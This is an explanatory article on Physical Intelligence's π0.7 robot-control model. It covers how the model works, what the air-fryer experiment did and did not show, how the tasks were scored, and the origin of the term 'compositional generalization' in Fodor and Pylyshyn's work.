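# The π0.7 air fryer experiment and compositional generalization in robots

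## What Physical Intelligence reported, and the background needed to follow it

π0.7 (read "pi zero point seven") is a model for controlling robots, which the American start-up Physical Intelligence announced on 16 April 2026. According to the announcement, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a robot running the model could load a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person talked it through the steps, although nobody at the company had collected demonstrations of that task. The company counts this among the "first signs of compositional generalization": the model had taken skills from different training tasks and put them together to do something new. Its point of comparison is the large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. A language model that can translate English into French, and that can also write in the data format JSON, can deliver a French translation in JSON.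 Robot models, in the company's account, had not yet shown that sort of recombination with physical skills.

Short retellings of the result tend to contain two errors. In *π0.7*, the technical paper behind the announcement, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) gave the robot points for opening the air fryer, picking up the sweet potato, placing it inside and closing the fryer. The scored task involved no cooking. The "two training examples" mentioned in some summaries are only the closest recordings that the company's staff found when they later searched a very large body of training data.

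### The vocabulary

A robot's *policy* is the learned program that determines its next movements from what it senses and the instruction it has been given. For a robot arm, the inputs are pictures from several cameras, the current angles of the joints and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". The output is a short burst of commands to the joints, after which the cameras supply new pictures and the cycle repeats. A thermostat follows a similar but much simpler rule, which turns a room temperature into "heating on" or "heating off", and an engineer can write it in one line. A rule for folding a shirt is much harder to write because the cloth lands differently every time, so researchers train the policy on recordings instead.

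One such recording is called an *episode*. It covers a robot's single attempt at a task and contains synchronized camera images, joint positions and commands. Most episodes come from *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot's arms remotely. Training then adjusts the policy until its commands resemble the ones the person gave in similar situations. In other episodes, an existing policy controls the robot. These recordings can also go into the training data, even if the attempt failed.

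Collecting robot data by teleoperation is slow. For one effort described in Lee (2026), *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots. Over 17 months, its workers drove the robots through more than 130,000 runs of simple chores, such as picking up objects and opening drawers.

The *embodiment* is the particular robot body, with its arms, grippers, cameras and reach. A driver who has learned to park a small car knows what parking a van involves, but has to steer differently. Ai and colleagues recorded most of their laundry folding on a pair of light arms, whose operators often tilt the gripper to hold the cloth against the table before lifting it. A grasp from straight above works better on the UR5e, a longer and much heavier industrial arm. Episodes from one body are therefore only partly useful for another, and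 a company with several kinds of robot cannot pool its recordings and expect every skill to carry over.

A robot attempts a task *zero-shot* when its model has no training data of that robot doing that task. Robotics researchers use the term both for tasks that nobody has recorded on any robot, such as loading the air fryer, and for tasks recorded only on other robots, such as folding laundry with the UR5e arms. In both cases the model can still draw on related training data, much as a cook following a new recipe already knows how to chop and fry. The term doesn't specify how much the new task differs from the training data, which matters for interpreting the sweet potato experiment.

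π0.7 is a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. To make one, researchers take a model that has already trained on images and text, much of it from the web, and train it further on robot episodes until it outputs movements. The approach goes back to Google's RT-2, of July 2023. A few months earlier Google had presented PaLM-E, a model that could look at a scene and produce a written command such as "move the blue block to the left", but that depended on a second, smaller model to turn the sentence into motion. RT-2 did without the go-between. As Lee explains, it received a camera image and a question about what the robot should do next, and it answered with a string of numbers that the robot read as a target position, an angle and an opening width for its gripper. The arm moved a few inches, the model received a fresh image, and after perhaps dozens of rounds the task was done.

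The demonstration that convinced RT-2's makers used a can of Coca-Cola and three framed photographs of celebrities. When told to move the can to Taylor Swift, the robot did so, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. The model had learned who she was from web data. The movement itself was ordinary, since Google's operators had spent those 17 months recording robots picking things up and putting them down. RT-2 could apply a familiar action to an unfamiliar name, and most of the progress that followed was of this type. Ai and colleagues likewise write that earlier robot models could reach for an object whose name was missing from their robot data, but could not carry out a new task. The air fryer result is interesting because the robot seems to have done the latter.

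### Why a new appliance used to mean new data

The usual way to get a robot to do a task was to record people doing it by teleoperation, train a policy on the recordings and see where it failed. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), the post opening the company's latest models to outside developers, describes the same process among its business partners. The obstacles were small, such as a garment that was inside out, an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop, or a manufactured part that landed in the wrong position. The remedy each time was to choose the next demonstrations to collect based on the failures.

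General-purpose models shortened the loop. Developers could start with a policy already trained on many tasks and *fine-tune* it, or train it a little further on the one task they cared about. Physical Intelligence found that 1 to 20 hours of data were enough to fine-tune its first model, π0, for a variety of tasks. But somebody still has to put the appliance in front of the robot, control its arms for those hours, and repeat the process for the next appliance.

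A robot able to use a toaster can still need to be taught to use an air fryer, because recognising an appliance and operating it draw on different parts of the training. A VLA may recognise an air fryer in a photograph from its web training data and still have no usable commands for gripping the handle and pulling out a basket that slides on a rail. Ai and colleagues write that earlier VLAs often struggled to carry out fluently even the instructions they had trained on, unless someone fine-tuned them for the task. The best results came from specialist policies, each trained for one job.

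Even after π0.7, businesses that need a robot to do one task dependably still collect data for it. The service that Physical Intelligence opened in October 2026 asks developers to upload their own data and fine-tune a model on it. One early customer, the robot maker Almond, repeated this process for four days before its robot could smooth the edges of small metal spacers.

### The company and its models

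Former Google DeepMind researchers and academics from Stanford and Berkeley founded Physical Intelligence in 2024. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) cites an October 2026 Bloomberg report that the company was seeking at least $1 billion from investors at a valuation of about $20 billion. The company wants to supply ready-made intelligence for other firms' robots. Physical Intelligence (2026) compares this to the way app developers now build on existing language models. The company therefore stands to gain if customers and investors believe that its models can take on new tasks with little new data.

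That is a reason to look closely at how the tests worked, especially since the company's own operators ran them, but not to dismiss them. The paper describes the model's shortcomings fairly openly.

The line of models began in October 2024 with π0, which the company trained on many tasks and several kinds of robot at once. Physical Intelligence hoped for a generalist that people could specialise "with only modest amounts of data". π0.5 followed in April 2025 and was meant to work in unfamiliar places. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes generalization, meaning the ability to do even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects, as the biggest challenge in robotics. The accompanying paper, *π0.5* (2025), reports a robot cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never encountered, where the rooms and their contents were new but the chores less so.

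π0.6, later in 2025, was a stronger base model. In tests that Ai and colleagues ran afterwards, it could still nest plastic containers and put a pouch into a backpack on a small robot when all the recordings came from a much larger one, a change of body that defeated π0.5. In November 2025 the company added π\*0.6, a version that it trained further by *reinforcement learning*: a policy practises a task on the robot, and training favours the behaviour that led to success. This improved speed and reliability, at the price of a separate specialist for each task. A memory system came in March 2026, for jobs longer than ten minutes. π0.7 inherits the memory and goes back to a single model for everything. Its main addition is a much fuller prompt, which tells the model how to do a task as well as what to do.

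Ai and colleagues found that, on tasks it had been trained on, π0.7 matched the specialist versions of π\*0.6 at making espresso, folding laundry and building cardboard boxes, and that it built more boxes and folded more button-up shirts per hour. It also did nearly as well as a set of π0.6 specialists, fine-tuned without reinforcement learning, on jobs such as making a peanut butter sandwich, peeling vegetables and changing a bin bag.

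The training data partly explains these results. The company trained π0.7 on the episodes that the π\*0.6 specialists had produced while practising, so the generalist could copy their behaviour. A version trained without any episodes from earlier policies did clearly worse on the espresso, laundry and box tasks. The comparison with the specialists shows that one model can perform many skills to a high standard, which had been in doubt and is a precondition for combining skills. The comparison does not show that the model can do a task that no earlier policy or teleoperator had performed for the training data.

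For the air fryer there was no specialist to copy, and it is harder to say where the ability came from. Loading an air fryer means opening a drawer, gripping a lumpy object, releasing it over a basket and pushing the drawer shut. The model may have combined these steps from robot episodes involving other kitchen equipment, or it may have drawn on videos of people and on what its web training data contained about air fryers. The company suspects a mixture of these sources.

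It is also unclear how much of the combining the model did. The person giving instructions decided that the air fryer should be open before the potato went in, and said so at the right moment. When the robot was given only the command to load the sweet potato, it had a few false starts and stopped partway through the task.

It is unclear how new the task was to π0.7. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes a clip from an outside dataset, used in π0.7's training, in which a different robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and places a bottle inside. Ai and colleagues concede that they cannot say for certain which tasks the model has never seen, because the training data is so large and varied.

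## How π0.7 turns an instruction into movement

### The backbone and the action expert

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Roughly 4 billion of them belong to the *backbone*, which began as Gemma3, an openly available Google model of images and text. Another 860 million belong to the *action expert*, a smaller network that produces the movements. The backbone processes the camera pictures and the prompt, and the action expert uses the results to compute commands for the joints.

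The division saves time, according to *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), because the software can process the pictures and text once, store the results, and rerun only the small action expert during the repeated calculations that produce a movement. The paper also reports that π0 performed better when the robot-specific inputs and outputs had their own set of parameters. The action expert in that first model had 300 million parameters. It has nearly tripled in size since 2024, while the backbone has grown only from 3 billion to 4 billion.

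The backbone receives up to four camera views: one from the front, one from each wrist and, on mobile robots, one from the rear. Each view includes up to six frames taken one second apart, so the input covers about the last five seconds. Earlier frames help when the robot's arm blocks the view of a handle, or when a grasp has just slipped and the next attempt needs a different angle.

Four cameras with six frames each produce 24 pictures, and processing them all in full would delay the robot. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes the compression method that π0.7 uses. The method cuts every picture into small patches. Most layers of the network compare patches only within the same picture, but every fourth layer also compares each patch with those in the same position in earlier frames. The network then discards the earlier frames and passes on only the current one, which now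 includes information from them. With six frames of 1,000 patches each, comparing every patch with every other would take 36 million comparisons, while this method needs about 6 million. The backbone receives as many *tokens*, the units in which it handles text and images, as it would for a single frame.

### What training optimises

Physical Intelligence states the goal of training, which is to make the recorded commands as probable as possible, in one line. In plain characters it reads:

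```
maximise over θ:   E_D [ log π_θ( a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t ) ]
```

- `θ` stands for the model's parameters, and `π_θ` for the policy that they define.
- `a_{t:t+H}` is an *action chunk*, the run of commands that starts at time `t` and lasts `H` steps. In π0.7, `H` is 50.
- `o_{t−T:t}` is what the robot has sensed over the last `T` steps, namely the camera pictures and the positions of its joints.
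- `C_t` is the context, meaning the whole prompt at that moment.
- The vertical bar means "given". The expression in round brackets is therefore the recorded chunk, given the observations and the prompt, and `π_θ` assigns a probability to it.
- `E_D` is the average over examples from the training data `D`. The logarithm makes the penalty steep when the model gives a very low probability to something that happened in the recording.

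Earlier models of this kind had the same training goal, but their only context was a short description of the task. The formula has no term for the quality of an episode, so the model learns to imitate clumsy attempts as strongly as skilful ones unless `C_t` distinguishes them. Most of what is new in π0.7 follows from this, because the company put much more information into `C_t`, which allowed it to put much more data into `D`.

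### From random noise to joint commands

A robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers per step, or 700 for a chunk of 50 steps. A network that predicted the average of the recorded movements would work poorly wherever there are several good ways to move. If half the teleoperators gripped a handle from the left and half from the right, the average would send the gripper into the middle of the handle.

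*Flow matching* is a way of producing one complete movement instead of an average. During training, the software takes a recorded chunk `A`, generates a chunk of random noise `ε` of the same size, and blends them:

```
A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε
```

Here `τ` runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded chunk). The action expert receives the blend and learns to output the direction from the noise to the recording, `A − ε`. (Black and colleagues write this as `ε − A`, but their rule for generating actions only works with the sign given here.) When the robot is running, there is no recorded chunk, so the action expert starts from fresh noise, predicts a direction, moves all the numbers a little way along it, and repeats. π0 took ten steps and π0.7 takes five.

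If the correct value of one of the 700 numbers is 0.8 and its starting noise is −0.4, the direction is 1.2, and five equal steps take the number through −0.16, 0.08, 0.32 and 0.56 to 0.8. The real predictions are less exact, and the direction can change between steps. Different starting noise may lead to a different movement, such as a grasp from the other side of the handle, but the grasp should still be usable.

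The backbone learns from a separate signal, by predicting the same movements as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model predicts words. *π\*0.6* (2025) describes this arrangement, and π0.7 keeps it. The action expert can use everything the backbone computes, but corrections from the action expert's training do not change the backbone.

Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands per second, so one chunk covers one second of movement. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 commands before a new chunk, based on newer pictures, replaces the rest, so it can react within about half a second if a drawer sticks or a potato rolls away. The UR5e arms carry out 20 commands per second, so a chunk covers two and a half seconds.

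Computing a chunk takes 38 milliseconds in the simplest configuration and up to 127 when the input includes earlier frames and subgoal images. To avoid freezing, the arm continues with the old chunk while the policy computes the new one, which must then continue the motion smoothly. The company trained the model for this by simulating delays of up to 12 steps, or 240 milliseconds on a 50 Hz robot.

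### What goes into the prompt

According to The Decoder, the company considers the training recipe more important than the architecture, and the prompt is the centre of that recipe. For the air fryer, the written part of a prompt could look like this:

```
Task: load a sweet potato into the air fryer.
Subtask: open the air fryer.
Speed: 3000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false.
Control mode: joint.
```

The camera pictures and any subgoal images come before this text, and the joint positions come after it.

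The task text gives the overall goal, and it is the only context the company's earlier models received. The subtask instruction gives the next step. To teach the model what these instructions mean, the company divided its episodes into segments and described each one in words. While the robot is running, a person or a high-level policy can supply the instruction. In the air fryer test, the person coaching the robot used these instructions to provide much of the task's structure.

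Verbal instructions leave out details about how to use the gripper. Physical Intelligence's example is "open the fridge door", which does not specify how the arm should take hold of the handle. A subgoal image adds such details by showing how the scene should look a few seconds later. π0.7 can use one for each of up to three cameras. The front view best shows where the objects should end up, and the wrist views show the position of the gripper.

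Episode metadata describes how well a recorded attempt went. The speed label is the length of the episode in steps, rounded to the nearest 500, so 3000 means about a minute on a 50 Hz robot. The quality label is a score from 1 to 5, and the mistake label marks whether the robot did something wrong within a segment, such as missing a grasp or carrying out the wrong subtask. Human annotators supply both. At run time the company always sets quality to 5 and mistake to false. It sets speed to the 15th percentile of episode lengths for the task, a pace that only the fastest 15 percent of recordings reached. There were no recordings of loading the air fryer, so the 3000 in the sample is an illustration.

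The last entry, the control mode, determines what the model's output numbers mean. They are target positions for the joints in joint mode and for the gripper in end-effector mode, where separate software converts them into joint positions. The training data contains both kinds of numbers, so the model needs the label to produce the right kind. Using its earlier models, the company compared the two modes on tasks transferred from one robot body to another and found no substantial difference.

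### The data that the labels make usable

Companies that train robot policies often filter their recordings and keep only good, consistent demonstrations. Physical Intelligence kept failed episodes and sloppy ones, too. Its training data for π0.7 includes:

- demonstrations on many kinds of robot, recorded in laboratories, in mock homes and in real ones;
- episodes in which earlier models controlled the robot during tests, some with a person stepping in to correct them;
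- robot datasets that other groups have published;
- videos that people filmed from their own point of view while doing tasks by hand;
- material from the web, including questions about images, exercises in locating objects, captioned videos and plain text.

Metadata labels slow or failed attempts as such, so the model can still learn from them how a drawer slides or how a dropped object behaves, without treating them as examples of good performance. Physical Intelligence makes the same point about test runs by earlier models, which could otherwise teach the new model worse habits.

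The company left out of the training data all episodes in which a model had controlled the robot during tests of generalization, including the tests in the π0.7 paper. π0.7 therefore did not train on earlier robot attempts to load the air fryer.

### Why training leaves parts of the prompt out

If every training example had a complete prompt, the model might perform badly whenever something was missing. The company therefore removes parts at random during training:

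| Input | How often training omits it |
|---|---|
| Subgoal images | 75% of examples |
| Subtask instruction | 30% of the examples that have subgoal images |
| All episode metadata | 15% of examples |
| Speed, quality or mistake label | 5% each, separately |
| Earlier camera frames | 30% of examples |
| Rear camera view, where there is one | 30% of examples |
| Control mode | never |

Physical Intelligence leaves out subgoal images so often because they make the exercise much easier. Given a picture of the present and one of the near future, the model only has to work out which movement leads from the first to the second, and the company found that it trained significantly faster with these images. When a subgoal image is included, the company sometimes leaves out the subtask instruction, since the image often contains the same information in more detail.

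Operators can therefore give the same model just a task, guide it with a sequence of instructions, or add subgoal images when words would be too vague.

Random omission also makes it possible to exaggerate the effect of a label, using a technique called *classifier-free guidance*. The action expert predicts a direction twice, once with the metadata and once without. The technique multiplies the difference by a guidance strength and adds the result to the prediction made with the metadata. If the prediction for one number is 1.0 with the metadata and 0.8 without, a guidance strength of 1.3 gives 1.0 + 1.3 × 0.2, or 1.26. The company used strengths between 1.3 and 2.2 to improve performance on dexterous tasks.

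### The world model

A separate network, the world model, produces the subgoal images while the robot is running. It takes the current camera images, the subtask instruction and the desired metadata, and generates images of how the scene should look once the subtask is complete. The world model has 14 billion parameters, almost three times as many as π0.7, though Physical Intelligence calls it lightweight.

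The company built it from BAGEL, an existing model that can interpret, edit and generate images, mainly because BAGEL had already trained on a large amount of web material. A model that has processed many photographs of kitchen appliances may be able to draw an air fryer with its basket pulled out, even if few robot episodes contain one. The policy then has to reach the state in the picture, which is closer to what it practised in training than following an unfamiliar instruction. In one test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the data only contained examples of moving it from the fridge to the microwave. Physical Intelligence describes the subgoal images as critical to the robot's success.

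To adapt BAGEL to robots, the company trained it to generate the last frame of segments taken from robot episodes and videos of people. It chose segments with especially good descriptions because it had found that the subgoal images were worse when the labels did not closely match the beginning and end of an action. It also mixed in public collections of edited images and videos so that the model would keep more of its general knowledge.

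A policy trained only on real future frames might respond badly to generated ones, which contain flaws that real frames lack. The company therefore gave π0.7 both during training. A quarter of the real frames came from the end of a segment, and the rest from random moments up to four seconds ahead.

Generating a set of subgoal images takes 1.25 seconds on four Nvidia H100 chips, about ten times as long as the slowest computation of an action chunk. The system requests a new set whenever the subtask instruction changes or when four seconds have passed since the last one.

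### Following one instruction through the system

Suppose the robot's left gripper is already holding the air fryer's handle, and the person coaching it gives the next command, "open the air fryer with the left hand". This is one of five commands that Physical Intelligence shows for the task. The robot runs at 50 Hz and uses 25 actions from each chunk, so the policy starts computing a new chunk every half second. For simplicity, suppose one of these computations begins just as the text of the command arrives.

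The world model immediately starts generating images of the opened air fryer, which takes 1.25 seconds. Meanwhile, the policy combines the new instruction with the current camera views and its latest subgoal images, which still show the gripper closing on the handle. Within 127 milliseconds, it turns random noise into 50 new commands. By then the robot has carried out six or seven commands from the old chunk, and the new movement continues from there.

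Each command gives a target position for every joint. A simple controller compares the target with the joint's actual position and drives the motor harder the further apart they are. A new target arrives every 20 milliseconds. If the gripper pulls at 10 centimetres per second, the basket moves out 5 centimetres over 25 commands.

The computations that begin at 0.5 and 1.0 seconds still use the old subgoal images. The new images arrive at 1.25 seconds, are first used in the computation that starts at 1.5 seconds, and begin to affect the motors at about 1.63 seconds. They might show the basket fully extended in the front view and the gripper still around the handle in the wrist view. For the first second and a half, the instruction is therefore the robot's only cue to start pulling. If the person has not given another command by 5.25 seconds, the world model starts generating a new set of images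 based on how far the basket has moved. A command to pick up the sweet potato would trigger a new set immediately.

### Evidence that the metadata matters

The company tested its labelling method on a familiar task, folding T-shirts and shorts. It ranked human operators' recordings by the quality and speed of the folding, and formed four training sets from the top 30, 50, 80, and 100 percent. It then trained two models from scratch on each set, one with episode metadata and one without.

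The average quality of the recordings falls as the training set grows. Physical Intelligence found that models trained with metadata kept improving as the set grew, while those trained without it could get worse. This suggests that metadata does more than help the model ignore poor recordings. If that were all it did, training on everything should have worked about as well as training on the best 30 percent. The weaker recordings evidently contained something useful, perhaps because they show the cloth in awkward positions that a skilled operator rarely gets into.

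A second experiment used the espresso, laundry and box tasks. The version trained without episodes from earlier policies did worse than the full model on all three, and so did a version trained without metadata. For both versions the gap was widest in successes per hour, which is plausible for the one without metadata because one of the missing labels describes speed. Test episodes range from excellent to useless, and the company concludes that the model needs both the episodes and the labels that distinguish the good ones from the bad.

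Both experiments used tasks from the training data, so they are good evidence that metadata helps a robot do a known job quickly and reliably. They are only indirect evidence about the air fryer, for which the company published no comparison without metadata. On short tasks that were new to the robot, the company tested the effect of the training data rather than the metadata. Performance dropped substantially when it removed the most varied fifth of its robot recordings.

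## What the air fryer experiment tested and found

Physical Intelligence ran the air fryer test on a mobile robot with two arms, each ending in a gripper with two parallel fingers. Both the kitchen and the task of putting a sweet potato into the fryer's pull-out basket were new to the model. The company tried the task under three conditions, which differed in how the robot learned what to do next.

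| Condition | What determines the next step | Data on this task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single command | π0.7, working from the overall goal | No demonstrations collected | Part of the task, after false starts; no score |
| Live coaching | A person giving instructions | No demonstrations collected | Success on video; scored in a chart |
| Autonomous running | A high-level policy | Instructions from coached runs | About the same score as with live coaching |

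"The robot can load an air fryer" fairly describes the coached and autonomous runs, but not what happened when the robot had only the single command.

### A single command

Under this condition, the full instruction was "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". Physical Intelligence regards the unfinished run in its video as a reasonable attempt. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a repost of a TechCrunch story, calls it a "passable attempt", while The Decoder counts it as a failure.

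The company writes more bluntly in its technical paper that simply asking for a long new task, such as cooking a sweet potato, "would not work", because such tasks have several stages and take up to five minutes. This is consistent with the video if "work" means finishing the task. A robot that opened the fryer, picked up the potato and then got stuck would have done half of what the company scores without getting the potato into the fryer.

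However, the video shows only one run, and the paper's charts give no score for the single command, so it is unclear whether the run was typical. It is also impossible to calculate how many points the coaching added, because that would require an average score for the same robot without a coach.

The task's length is a plausible reason for the difficulty. Five minutes of movement at 50 commands per second takes 15,000 commands. The robot replaces its plan after every 15 or 25 commands, so it needs 600 to 1,000 action chunks in a row. The camera frames cover only about the last five seconds, so the model has to judge its progress from the current scene. A closed air fryer looks the same from outside whether or not it contains a potato, so the best clue may be whether a potato is still on the counter. With an instruction such as "close the air fryer", the model doesn't have to work this out.

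### Live coaching

In the coached runs, a person gave the robot one short instruction after another. The paper illustrates the air fryer task with five of them:

1. "grasp the handle of the air fryer with the left hand"
2. "open the air fryer with the left hand"
3. "pick up the sweet potato with the right hand"
4. "put the sweet potato into the air fryer"
5. "close the air fryer"

Physical Intelligence compares these instructions with the directions one might give a person using the appliance for the first time. They specify the order of the steps and, for the first three, which arm to use, but not where to grip the potato, how hard to pull the basket or when to let go. π0.7 had to determine those details itself, and with the instructions it could load the fryer.

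The company argues that following such instructions is harder than it seems, because the model has to connect each detailed phrase with the right object and motion. For example, opening a fryer with a sliding basket takes a different movement than opening a microwave with a hinged door. A model that has learned "open" mainly from doors might swing its arm sideways when it tries to open the fryer.

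The company coached π0.7 both with and without subgoal images. It also coached two of its earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6, through the same tasks. None of the models had trained on robot movements for these tasks.

### Autonomous running

After coaching the robot several times, the company used the instructions a person had given at each stage to fine-tune a high-level policy, based on the same Gemma3 model as π0.7's backbone. Nobody had to drive the arms to collect new data. The policy then replaced the person in giving π0.7 instructions. In the video of this condition, the world model also supplied subgoal images.

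The term "zero-shot" fits only one part of this system, π0.7, which still had no demonstrations of loading the air fryer. The high-level policy had trained on instructions for that task. The company says there were several coached runs but does not give the number.

It is also unclear how much the high-level policy had to learn. The order of the steps hardly varies, so if the autonomous runs took place in the same kitchen with the same fryer, the policy could have given nearly the same five instructions every time. It would still have needed to recognise when each step was complete, because telling the robot to insert the potato while the basket is half closed would spoil the run. The autonomous result is therefore better evidence that the robot can learn a routine from spoken guidance than that it can plan how to use an unfamiliar appliance.

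### What earned points

The air fryer was one of three new kitchen tasks that the company used to test coaching on longer jobs. The other two were emptying an air fryer and toasting half a bagel in a toaster oven. Each had its own scoring scheme:

| Task | Maximum score | What earned a point |
|---|---|---|
| Loading an air fryer | 4 | Opening the fryer; picking up the sweet potato; placing it inside; closing the fryer |
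| Unloading an air fryer | 2 | Getting all the food out of the fryer; getting all of it onto a plate |
| Toasting a bagel | 7 | Opening the oven; inserting the bagel; closing the oven; turning the knob; fetching a plate; taking out the toast; placing it on the plate |

In the paper, the company introduces the loading task as "using an air fryer to cook a sweet potato", which may be why some retellings describe the robot as cooking. But the robot got no credit for setting a temperature or time, or for switching the appliance on.

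The bagel task is closer to ordinary appliance use. The robot had to turn a knob to start the toasting, and later fetch a plate from an overhead cabinet and serve the result. One instruction identified the knob by its position at the bottom right of the oven. The robot's score did not depend on whether the bread browned.

The company used eight fake fries for the unloading task. The robot earns the second point only if every piece ends up on the plate, so a robot that removed all eight but dropped one on the counter would score 50%, the same as if it had dropped all eight there.

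The loading task is scored more leniently. A robot could open the fryer, pick up the potato, drop it next to the basket and close the fryer again. Under a literal reading of the rules, it would earn three points out of four even though the fryer was empty. The rules also don't require the robot to complete each step on the first try, so a run with several missed grasps could presumably still earn full marks. In a separate test, in which a robot had to find an object in a drawer, the company awarded a point only if the robot opened the correct drawer on the first try.

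### The published scores

The company presents the results as bar charts of task progress but does not give the values on the bars or in the text. The charts are therefore more useful for comparing models than for finding each one's exact score.

With live coaching, π0.7 scored much higher than π0.5 and π0.6, which the company says performed very poorly. Subgoal images improved π0.7's performance further.

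Physical Intelligence attributes the earlier models' low scores mainly to their weakness at following instructions. If that is correct, the scores are a poor measure of how well those models could have performed the movements. A model that does not respond properly to "grasp the handle" will earn few points even if it has learned to pull out drawers. π0.7 also had a fuller prompt and a larger, more varied dataset than its predecessors, and the chart does not show the separate effect of each.

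A second chart compares live coaching with autonomous running on five tasks: the three appliance tasks, scooping rice into a rice cooker, and moving a plate of food from a microwave to a fridge. The company found that the autonomous system roughly matched the coached one on all five, so a person did not have to coach the robot through these tasks once the high-level policy had been trained.

The paper does not give the number of runs behind any of these scores, and the captions do not describe error bars or any other measure of uncertainty. The company did give the number of attempts for a separate shirt-folding comparison, for which ten human operators made three attempts each.

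A success rate measured over only a few runs is imprecise. If a robot completes a task in 8 out of 10 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate extends from about 49% to 94%. With 40 successes in 50 runs, the observed rate is still 80%, but the interval narrows to between about 67% and 89%. Estimates of average task progress also become more precise with more runs, though the calculation is slightly different. A few runs could be enough to show a large gap between π0.7 and its predecessors, but showing that two conditions perform about equally well takes more, because a small test can easily miss a real difference.

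The paper does not give a separate success rate for loading the air fryer either. The company reports overall success rates of 60% to 80% for new tasks and new combinations of task and robot, but does not give a figure for the air fryer. TechCrunch reported a rise from 5% to 95% after the team reworded its instructions, but those figures do not come from these charts.

### Task progress and success rate

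The charts show task progress, which gives credit for unfinished work. A success rate counts only the runs that the robot completes in full. For the loading task, the two measures are:

```
task progress = total points earned / (4 × number of runs)
success rate  = runs earning all 4 points / number of runs
```

If the robot opened the fryer, picked up the potato and placed it inside in all ten runs, but never closed the basket, it would earn 30 of the 40 available points. Its task progress would be 75% and its success rate would be zero.

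A second robot might load the fryer perfectly in 15 of 20 runs and achieve nothing in the other five. Its score would also be 75% (60 of 80 points), but so would its success rate. The two robots would have bars of the same height in the company's charts, even though the first would need help every time, if only with the final push, and the second could usually do the whole job alone.

Task progress does put limits on the success rate. If `M` is the maximum score, `P` the task progress and `S` the success rate, then:

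```
M × P − (M − 1) ≤ S ≤ P
```

The success rate is highest, and equal to task progress, when every failed run earns nothing. It is lowest when every failed run misses just one point. (Where the formula gives a negative lower limit, the limit is zero.) The possible range depends on how many points a task has:

| Task progress | Success rate when unloading (2 points) | When loading (4 points) | When toasting (7 points) |
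|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50–75% | 0–75% | 0–75% |
| 80% | 60–80% | 20–80% | 0–80% |
| 90% | 80–90% | 60–90% | 30–90% |

A robot that scores 90% must therefore be fairly dependable at the unloading task, but not necessarily at the bagel task. For the same reason, comparing bar heights across tasks can be misleading.

Task progress is still useful to measure because it can distinguish between two models that both have a success rate of zero. One might never find the handle, while the other does everything except close the basket. Researchers trying to improve a model need that information. The success rate matters more to someone who wants the robot to cook dinner, but the company published only task progress for the air fryer.

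### How errors compound over several steps

A robot can be good at every step and still fail often at the whole task. If it succeeds at each of the four loading steps 90% of the time, and a failure at one step does not affect the chance of success at the others, its chance of completing all four is:

```
0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656
```

If a robot has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each step, it has about a 66% chance of completing all four steps of loading the air fryer and a 48% chance of completing all seven steps of toasting a bagel. To complete either task in 90% of runs, it would need to succeed at each step about 97.4% of the time when loading the fryer and 98.5% when toasting the bagel. This helps to explain an earlier observation by Physical Intelligence that training on human demonstrations can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but getting it to succeed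 every time is very hard.

The same robot's task progress score could also depend on what happens after a mistake. If the run ends at the first failed step, the robot earns an average of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 points, or 3.1 out of 4 (77%). If someone corrects each failure so that the robot can attempt the remaining steps, its expected score is 90%.

A coach who allows a second attempt can make an even bigger difference. If the robot fails a step 10% of the time, and its second attempt is as good as its first, it will fail twice in a row only 1% of the time. Its chance of completing all four steps then rises from 66% to 96% with the same model. Real failures are less independent, since a potato that is too wide for the gripper will probably cause trouble on the second attempt too. Even so, the rules on retries and time limits matter, and the published scoring scheme for the air fryer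 includes neither.

The high-level policy adds another source of error. If π0.7 carried out 95% of steps correctly with a human coach, and the high-level policy gave the right instruction at the right time in 95% of cases, the autonomous system would succeed at about 90% of steps, because both have to go well. If each step is scored separately, the chart's two bars would show 95% and 90%, which most people would call roughly equal. But the coached robot would complete all four steps in 81% of runs, and the autonomous one in only 66%.

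## What "compositional generalization" means

The air fryer scores measure how much of the task the robot completed. Physical Intelligence also claims that the robot did this by "recombining skills from various tasks", which the company calls *compositional generalization*. The term comes from research on language and thought, where it has a stricter meaning than in the π0.7 paper. Researchers in that field have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks can do it.

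### An argument about minds

A native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, called this property of language *systematicity*, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. They contrasted it with learning from a phrase book. A tourist could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

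Systematicity concerns the rules for combining words, not vocabulary, so someone can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". It also depends on each word making roughly the same contribution to every sentence it appears in, which Fodor and Pylyshyn called the principle of compositionality. Idioms are the exception, because knowing what "kick" and "bucket" mean doesn't help anyone understand that a man who kicked the bucket has died.

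Their target was connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple connected units rather than a system that manipulates symbols according to rules. The argument has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement.
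3. Thoughts in a connectionist network have no such parts. A unit for "John loves the girl" shares nothing with a unit for "the girl loves John", so a network can have either one without the other.
4. The mind is therefore not a connectionist network, although a network might serve as the hardware for a symbol system.

Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that although somebody could build a network with both thoughts, nothing in the design of such networks would prevent gaps, so the theory could not explain why people don't have them. They expected animals to be systematic too. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn the reverse.

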